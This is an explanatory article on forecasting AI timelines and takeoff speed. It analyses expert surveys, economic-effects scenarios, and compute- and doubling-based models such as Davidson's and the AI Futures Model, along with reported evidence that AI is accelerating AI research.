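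The institute used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include any time it takes to persuade their colleagues.

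The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach agreement before 2100. If it does, experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

The experts' 25%-to-75% interval covers 26 years, about 1.1 times the median wait of 24 years. It looks narrow beside the 10%-to-90% intervals above partly because it covers only the middle half of the forecast. It is also narrow because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts give a one-fifth chance that AGI comes later or never, which would all be added to the late tail.

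Putting them back is simple arithmetic. An event with a 50% chance of happening by 2050, given an overall 80% chance of happening before 2100, has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of happening by 2050. The three conditional dates therefore correspond to chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the curve reaches only 80% by 2100. Drawing straight lines between these points gives approximate quartiles for the full forecast:

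| Chance | Assuming AGI before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |
| Width from 25% to 75% | 26 years | about 49 years |

The median moves by only seven years, but the interval almost doubles, and its relative width rises from 1.1 to about 1.6. The 2091 date is the roughest estimate because no published point lies between 2065 and 2100. The calculation also combines the median answers to two separate questions, so it may not describe any one expert's view. On these numbers, a 90% date can't fall before 2100 and may not exist at all.

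Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 affects late forecasts most. The assumption excludes only 2% of the probability for someone who is 98% sure that it will, but half for someone who gives it a 50% chance. The rest of that person's forecast has to fit into the next 74 years. Comparing conditional intervals therefore makes late forecasters look more certain of the date than they are, and could hide the pattern that the older surveys show.

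The medians of the panel's two expert groups are only three years apart, too close to test that pattern. The individual forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* provides a sharper contrast, giving AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It doesn't assume that AGI comes before 2100. It defines AGI as able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a somewhat different standard from the panel's, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.

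His interval covers 18 years, much less than the panel's 49 without the 2100 assumption, but it is wider than the panel's relative to the median wait. His median is only eight years after 2026, so his interval is about 2.3 times his median wait, compared with 1.6 times for the panel. Most of his interval lies after his median, partly because AI might hit "some kind of wall" or run short of computing power. He also leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

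## Why can a fast scenario be narrow in dates but wide in outcomes?

Fast progress shortens the wait for a milestone, so misjudging the pace by a given percentage shifts the expected date by fewer years. But when AI is improving quickly, an error of even one year makes a large difference to what it can do by then. A fast scenario can therefore have a narrow range of dates and still leave the state of the world in a particular year very uncertain.

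### Doubling times and dates

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate, and that a milestone is a known number of doublings away. Then

wait = D × t

where D is the number of doublings still needed and t is the time each one takes. With D = 7, capability has to grow 128-fold. One forecaster's best guess for t is 4 months and another's is 12 months. Each thinks the true figure could be as little as half the guess or as much as twice it.

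| Best guess for t | Range for t | Expected wait | Range of waits | Absolute width | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 to 8 months | 28 months | 14 to 56 months | 42 months | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 6 to 24 months | 84 months | 42 to 168 months | 126 months | 1.5 |

The two forecasters know the doubling time equally well, but the slower forecast has an interval three times as wide. In both forecasts, the latest date is four times as far away as the earliest. The HLAI attendees' forecasts fit this pattern because they are earlier and proportionally narrower.

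Uncertainty about the number of doublings has the same effect. If both forecasters knew their doubling times exactly but thought the milestone could be 5 to 9 doublings away, the faster one's range would run from 20 to 36 months and the slower one's from 60 to 108 months, which is again three times as wide.

These results depend on the assumption that errors in the doubling time are proportional to its length. If each forecaster instead knew the doubling time to within two months either way, the wait would be 14 to 42 months in the fast forecast and 70 to 98 months in the slow one. Both intervals would be 28 months wide, so the slow forecast would be much more certain relative to the length of the wait. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how steady measured doubling times have been.

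Fast growth also does little to narrow the range of dates if nobody knows when it will begin, as in the earlier example of the forecaster waiting for a missing discovery.

### Errors in level and errors in date

Near a milestone, a capability path is roughly a straight line, and its slope converts one kind of error into the other:

error in date ≈ error in level / slope

error in level ≈ slope × error in date

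Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises by 2 percentage points a year on one path and by 20 on another. If a forecaster overestimates today's share by 10 points, the predicted date for a milestone will be five years too early on the slow path but only six months too early on the fast one. But if the forecaster gets the timing of progress wrong by one year, the predicted share for a given year will be off by 2 points on the slow path and by 20 on the fast one.

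When AI improves quickly, forecasters' mistakes about its current level or the level a milestone requires have less effect on the predicted date, but their mistakes about timing have more effect on predictions of what AI can do in a given year.

### Two paths through 2040

A straight line can't describe a whole transition, because the share of tasks can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, stays within those limits:

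share of tasks = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint)))

The share reaches 50% at the midpoint, and k sets how steeply it rises. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. Of two invented paths with a 2040 midpoint, the slow one takes 20 years to make that rise (k ≈ 0.22) and the fast one takes two (k ≈ 2.2).

If the midpoint could come up to five years earlier or later, the range of dates for 50% is 2035 to 2045 on both paths. The possible shares in a given year are very different:

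| Year | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% to 25% | almost 0% |
| 2040 | 25% to 75% | almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 2050 | 75% to 96% | almost 100% |

By 2040, the fast path might not have begun its climb, or might have finished it. The straight-line rule works acceptably for the slow path, where it predicts an error of 27 points instead of 25, but for the fast path it predicts 275 points, which is impossible.

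The fast path gives a wide range only around the transition. Its ranges for 2030 and 2050 are much narrower than the slow path's, so a steep capability path doesn't make every long-term forecast more uncertain.

On the fast path, the share in 2040 is also unlikely to be near the middle of its range. If every midpoint from 2035 to 2045 is equally likely, there is only a one-in-five chance that the share lies between 10% and 90%. A planner who prepared for the average of 50% would probably face a share below 10% or above 90%.

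So far both paths have had the same range of dates. Suppose instead that the forecaster knows the fast path's midpoint to within one year either way, while the slow path's could still be five years off. The fast scenario is then narrower in dates, with a range of two years against ten, but wider in outcomes, because its share of tasks in 2040 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, against 25% to 75% for the slow one. The forecaster would have to know the fast path's midpoint to within six months to make its 2040 range as narrow as the slow path's.

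### Three scenarios for 2030

Uncertainty about how the share of tasks AI can do affects the economy widens the range of outcomes further. Suppose economists know AI's effect on growth only to within a factor of two. If their best guess is that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year, the range is 0.1 to 0.4, but if their best guess is 2 points, the range is 1 to 4. More capable AI would therefore widen the range even if everybody knew exactly when it would arrive.

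Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The survey can show whether fast progress widens the range of outcomes, but not whether it narrows the range of dates, because the scenarios fix the date.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) finished. After checking who met its criteria, the team kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Most of the economists work on growth and technological change or on the economics of AI. The AI experts are 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations. The team also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

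| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
| Robots | They unload dishwashers in some homes | They wash dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

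The scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents had to pick the best overall match, since AI might advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. The average probabilities were similar across the groups:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
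| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Individuals differed much more than these averages do. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### Growth and work under each scenario

The team asked about annual growth in GDP, averaged over five years, and about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Growth was 2.4% in the latest five-year period, and participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the rapid scenario and for an overall forecast that allows for all three. The table shows the economists' median answers, with the 10th-to-90th percentile range in brackets:

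| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) |

As expected, the range for growth is wider in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. It is 4.3 points wide for 2025–2029, compared with 3.0 overall, and 6.0 points wide two decades later, compared with 4.6 overall. Relative to the median, the width barely changes, much as it did for dates in the older surveys.

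Even at the upper end, 7% a year, output would double in about ten years, whereas Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling. In their written reasons, economists cited the decades that electrification and personal computers took to raise productivity, along with shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political conflict. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have anchored too strongly on the historical data shown in the survey.

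The economists' participation ranges are about as wide in the rapid scenario as they are overall, at 7.6 points against 7.7 for 2030 and 15.5 against 15.0 for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the working paper, correctly cites the 2050 range of 45.5% to 61% as a sign of substantial uncertainty under rapid progress, but the economists were almost equally uncertain without assuming rapid progress. That assumption mainly lowered their forecasts, by several points.

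The other groups' participation ranges do widen. Their forecasts for 2050 were:

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 59.7% (53.7 to 65.0) | 54.0% (45.7 to 61.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 58.2% (52.0 to 64.0) | 54.6% (46.8 to 63.0) |
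| General public | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 60.0% (56.9 to 64.0) | 58.0% (53.3 to 62.5) |

The economists' result may partly reflect who happened to answer. In February 2026 the institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes 54 economists. Their range for participation in 2050 widened from 8.9 points overall to 12.5 under rapid progress.

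Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts by fitting a distribution to each person's answers and averaging the distributions. Like the average curves in the ESPAI, the result mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. By this measure, the participation range for 2030 does widen, from about 8 points overall to 11 under rapid progress. Much of the widening probably comes from disagreement. For 2050, the middle half of the economists' best guesses covers about 5 points overall but 10 in the rapid scenario.

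The overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress, so comparing it with the rapid scenario does not fully separate the two. The team therefore calculated what each person's answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. The standard deviation of growth in 2025–2029, which measures how spread out the possible values are, was 1.36 points for those two scenarios and 1.98 for the rapid one. The rapid scenario had the larger standard deviation in every group, for both years and for all five outcomes analysed this way, which also included unemployment, household income and inequality.

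Part of this gap may come from how the team defined the scenarios. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI that just meets the description while another imagined AI far beyond it. Their forecasts would then differ partly because they assumed different capabilities. A simpler explanation is that the economy's response is hard to predict, which fits one respondent's written explanation. The respondent wrote that rapid progress could speed up innovation and automate more kinds of work, but could also bring costly retooling and unreliable systems that hold down measured growth.

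### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Two economists may forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over AI's economic impact is mainly about the AI. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. The calculation compares rapid progress with the other two scenarios combined. For economists, the shares were:

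| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

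Disagreement about how AI would affect growth by 2030 thus accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about whether progress will be rapid. The team concludes that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects. It also finds that individual uncertainty accounts for more variance than either kind of disagreement, except in the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050. In those forecasts, disagreement about the outcome makes up 62% of the variance and individual uncertainty about it makes up 34%.

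The figure for disagreement about AI is tiny largely because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Even a sharp dispute over whether rapid progress will happen can't change the growth forecast much, so the tiny figure doesn't mean that economists agree about AI. If 14% of them were certain of rapid progress and the other 86% were certain it wouldn't happen, and the average growth forecasts for the scenarios stayed the same, disagreement about the scenario would still account for only about 5% of the variance in 2030.

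The paper's appendix gives an invented example in which rapid AI progress has larger effects on growth. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Disagreement about the scenario then contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about the outcome contributes 3%. Cunningham's claim could therefore hold among people who expect AI to transform the economy, even though it fails for this sample of economists.

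Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that some disagreement about AI is counted as disagreement about economics, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress will forecast different growth for the combined category. This misclassified share is probably small, roughly 1% or 2% of the variance, since the two scenarios' median growth forecasts for 2030 are only 0.6 points apart.

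Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood the same scenario differently. They think the effect was limited, because those who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The median economist in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet both groups' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%. The two samples differ in other ways, but groups can evidently hold very different beliefs about AI and still make similar growth forecasts.

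### No option below "slow"

The institute had used much the same three scenarios in an earlier survey of its panel. In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the scenarios leave out the possibility of little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI writes respectable short stories, resolves most customer complaints and plans a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent. Bouchard considers that close to AGI and would have preferred a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

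Bouchard worries that calling this much progress "slow" leads respondents to treat it as a minimum and raises their expectations. Surveys about AI are sensitive to wording, as the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians shows. Bouchard also cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events.

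Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote both the panel report and the economists' survey, replied in a personal capacity. Murphy argued that "slow" also covers anything slower, because respondents choose the *best* match. Murphy added that the question wasn't meant to capture the extremes, that other questions in the survey cover a wider range, and that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some panellists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy agreed that wording matters but regarded the extinction example as a separate problem, the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities.

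The "best match" instruction gives a respondent who expects stagnation an answer to choose, but it doesn't address anchoring. Bouchard points out that researchers could measure how much the options influenced people only by comparing the results with those from a differently worded version. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, doubted that the effect was large but accepted that the question might have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

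The institute did change how it reported the results, in response to a different criticism. The panel question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as probabilities, which are different. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" would answer 30%, and so would someone who is 99% sure. In December 2025 the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

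Bouchard's objection casts more doubt on the scenario probabilities in the economists' survey than on the outcome ranges. The 38.6% that economists gave to "slow" covers both the progress described in that scenario and every slower path, including complete stagnation. The 14% for "rapid" may be too high if the options made fast progress seem normal. The growth range under rapid progress doesn't depend on how likely respondents think that scenario is. The median for the slow scenario is harder to interpret, because some economists may have been thinking of the written description and others of a world in which AI barely improves.

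## How long do forecasters expect takeoff itself to last?

Forecasts of takeoff length run from a few months to several decades. In surveys, the median AI researcher gives about a 10% chance that machines will become vastly superhuman within two years of matching people. Forecasters who model automated AI research often think one to three years is enough for that change. Some of the gap arises because forecasters define the start and end of takeoff differently. They also disagree about whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up its own improvement.

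### What AI researchers have answered

Müller and Bostrom asked about takeoff directly in their 2012–13 survey. Respondents estimated how likely superintelligence would be within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, in the survey's weaker sense of the term. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years, according to the results on the website of PT-AI, a philosophy of AI conference.

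The 30-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. If respondents had spread their answers evenly between 0% and 100%, it would have been only about 29, so opinion was closer to polarised than to merely varied. The groups also differed:

| Group | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
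| Philosophy of AI | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 2050 | 5% | 50% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This fits the AGI group, the largest of the four surveyed, much better than the most cited authors, who gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within that time.

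Grace and colleagues asked three questions on the subject in the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI. One presented an argument for an *intelligence explosion*: if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further improvements, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, a category covering 41% to 60%. The other two questions asked about fixed periods after HLMI:

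| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

According to these answers, the chance of vastly superhuman AI reaches 50% somewhere between 2 and 30 years after HLMI. That point comes after about 24 years if the chance rises by the same amount each year, or about 17 if it rises by the same amount each time the wait doubles. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the median respondent expects this stage to take a couple of decades.

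Opinions about takeoff have also been far more stable than opinions about dates. Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds, the median date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, while the only median on takeoff that changed was the 30-year figure for vastly superhuman AI, which rose from 50% to 60%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so small shifts may not show up in the medians, but respondents evidently came to expect HLMI sooner without expecting a much faster takeoff after it.

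### Why median dates can't be subtracted

Surveys more often report a median date for each of two milestones, and it is tempting to subtract one from the other. The result isn't the median takeoff length. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| B | 2035 | 2055 | 20 years |
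| C | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |

Her median date for human-level AI is 2035 and her median for superintelligence is 2051, 16 years later, but her median takeoff lasts one year. The two median dates come from different futures, B and C, so the gap between them doesn't measure how long takeoff lasts.

Subtracting the mean dates gives the mean length of takeoff, which is a little over seven years here. This fails if the forecaster assigns any probability to a milestone never arriving, because its mean date is then infinite. Estimating how long takeoff will last therefore requires asking forecasters about it directly or using a model that calculates both dates within each simulated future.

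### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model treats takeoff as a gap in *effective compute*, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. His best guess is that AGI, which he defines as AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, would take about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. He thinks AI that could do 20% of those tasks would need about 10,000 times less. If effective compute grew at a steady rate, then

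takeoff length in years = log(gap) / log(annual growth factor)

Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and considers a hundredfold possible. The formula gives:

| Gap | 5-fold growth a year | 20-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |

The growth rate in the model changes over time because companies spend more on research as AGI approaches, and AI takes over a growing share of the work of improving algorithms and chips. In the simulations, this automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

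The size of the gap is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. Davidson's argument for a small gap is based on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes only about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase in compute might take AI from 20% to 100%.

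His main argument for a large gap is that AI's strengths are uneven. AI might do 20% of tasks by using its speed, memory and large amounts of data, yet remain far from doing the rest. He points out that machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, using methods that were far from able to automate all of them. The comparison with chimpanzees omits this possibility because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

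Davidson gave the following chances that takeoff would be shorter than a given length, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. In the middle column, takeoff runs from AI that can do 20% of AI research tasks to AI that can do all of them. The last column again covers the whole economy, but assumes that training AGI takes 100,000 times less compute than his best guess.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks | All cognitive tasks, if AGI is easier to train |
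|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Measuring takeoff differently lengthens his median estimate from three years to perhaps five or six, although his beliefs about AI stay the same. He expects developers to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. So by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, which would make progress faster from the start.

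Davidson warned that his probabilities weren't robust, least of all the one for three months. They are also conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, which probably makes takeoff look faster. He finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that AGI is extremely hard to train, and the harder it is to train, the less likely it is to arrive by 2100.

His best guess is that the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, will take less than a year, because AGI would supply an enormous amount of labour for AI research. This stage is the closest match to the period in the ESPAI, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would end within two years. The survey's end point is slightly different because it includes physical professions such as surgery, but that can hardly explain a difference between months and decades.

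### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on AI research and divides progress into three stages. The first stage is the automation of coding, and its milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The model dates this milestone largely by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, so the estimated date depends heavily on how that trend continues.

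Faster coding helps researchers run experiments, but somebody still has to choose which ones to run and work out what the results mean. The model's term for this skill is *research taste*. The second stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

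In the final stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, defined as exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. This stage takes months in some simulations and much longer in others, where self-improvement stalls and AI needs more computing power to advance further.

The outcome turns largely on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes b times as long as its predecessor, then

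time for n doublings = T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, take about 1.6 years when b is 0.7, five years when b is 1 and 13 years when b is 1.2. When b is below 1, the total time stays below T / (1 − b) for any number of doublings, until progress runs into some physical or intellectual limit.

Two forces determine b: better research taste gets more out of every experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. In a simplified model, research effort is proportional to AI's capability A, and the effort needed for a further 1% improvement grows as A^β. Then b = 2^(β − 1). Progress speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1, so a modest error about how quickly ideas get harder to find can switch a forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

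The AI Futures Project estimated b for research taste alone, without more computing power or better coding. With forecaster Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. A value of roughly 0.7 was behind *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of an intelligence explosion. Even when b is above 1, takeoff continues because the supply of computing power keeps growing.

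Lifland then adjusted the model's results using his own judgement. He raised the probability of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year from 26% to 30%, and in less than three years from 43% to 60%. One reason was that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Another was that AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

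He was far less certain about when takeoff would begin. He gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His belief interval for the start of takeoff therefore spanned nearly six decades, although he thought takeoff itself would more likely than not be over within three years. He was in the same position as the invented colleague who is waiting for a missing discovery.

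Kokotajlo, who works on the same model, put his medians at 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher. For takeoff, he started with the model's results under his own settings, then moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He described the resulting distribution as "eyeballed" and trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

The group's forecast dates have since changed a lot. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

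Together, those date forecasts also limit the length of takeoff. If AI masters research before it masters all other white-collar work, each of these forecasters must give at least a 35% chance that both milestones fall within the 14 months after the update and are therefore less than 14 months apart. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He worries that others are treating the fastest case as the baseline.

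### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, simulations in which AI arrives early also tend to have faster takeoffs. Among simulations in which AI reaches an older milestone called the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a value of b below that of *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because some settings make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone. The group also assumed that the rates at which AI improves at coding and at research taste are correlated, so the result partly reflects that assumption.

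Davidson also ties early arrival to fast takeoff. If AGI requires 100,000 times less compute than his best guess, he forecasts that it will come sooner and that the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year will rise from 25% to 40%. Among Müller and Bostrom's four groups, those that gave earlier dates for HLMI also gave superintelligence a higher chance of following quickly, though four groups is a very small sample.

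Kokotajlo doubts this because, if AGI comes late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by then, and the first method that works may be very inefficient. AI could then improve extremely quickly just by using the available chips better. On this argument, a long wait leads to a sudden takeoff. Both models include this possibility, but it isn't their typical result.

A slower pace can also lengthen takeoff without changing how it works. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting about 50% longer.

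### Can AI research feed on itself?

Cotra contrasts two versions of the feedback loop in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, software alone is enough, so AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while factories and laboratories look much as they did before. On the slow view, the loop closes only when AI also automates the physical work behind it, including making chips. Progress still accelerates, but people outside AI companies would see the physical economy change before AI could do all scientific research. Cotra suspects that many sceptics instead think automated science would speed up research only modestly or merely stop it from slowing down.

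The case for the slow view rests on the work that AI can't speed up. If AI does a share s of research in no time at all and the rest continues at its old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating 20% of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast, and automating 90% makes it only ten times as fast. An AI company might have a million tireless AI researchers and still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Getting more chips takes longer because the supply chain is complex. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI with better judgment about which experiments to run would need fewer of them for the same result, and that once AI can do all the work, humans will no longer slow it down.

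For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, though they may have joined their companies because they already expected rapid progress.

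In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the next year would bring much empirical evidence about takeoff speed. Some came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an 11-week investigation of the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

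If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 when it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. By that measure, Anthropic is already about where he expected takeoff to begin, though the comparison covers only one company, and AI research may well be ahead of the rest of the economy.

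METR's finding is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't settle whether b is below 1. A constant twofold boost to research wouldn't cause an explosion, because its effect fades as ideas become harder to find. The model behind *AI 2027* mistakenly treated such a boost as doubling the growth of software efficiency forever. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its 2025 model, which is one reason that model gave later dates. For takeoff to accelerate, the boost has to keep growing faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time, but a year of data can't show which will grow faster.

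Much of the boost from AI still depends on people. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In informal polls, staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and even a real twelvefold gain might not speed up the company much. If it applied to 45% of the work and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.7 times as fast.

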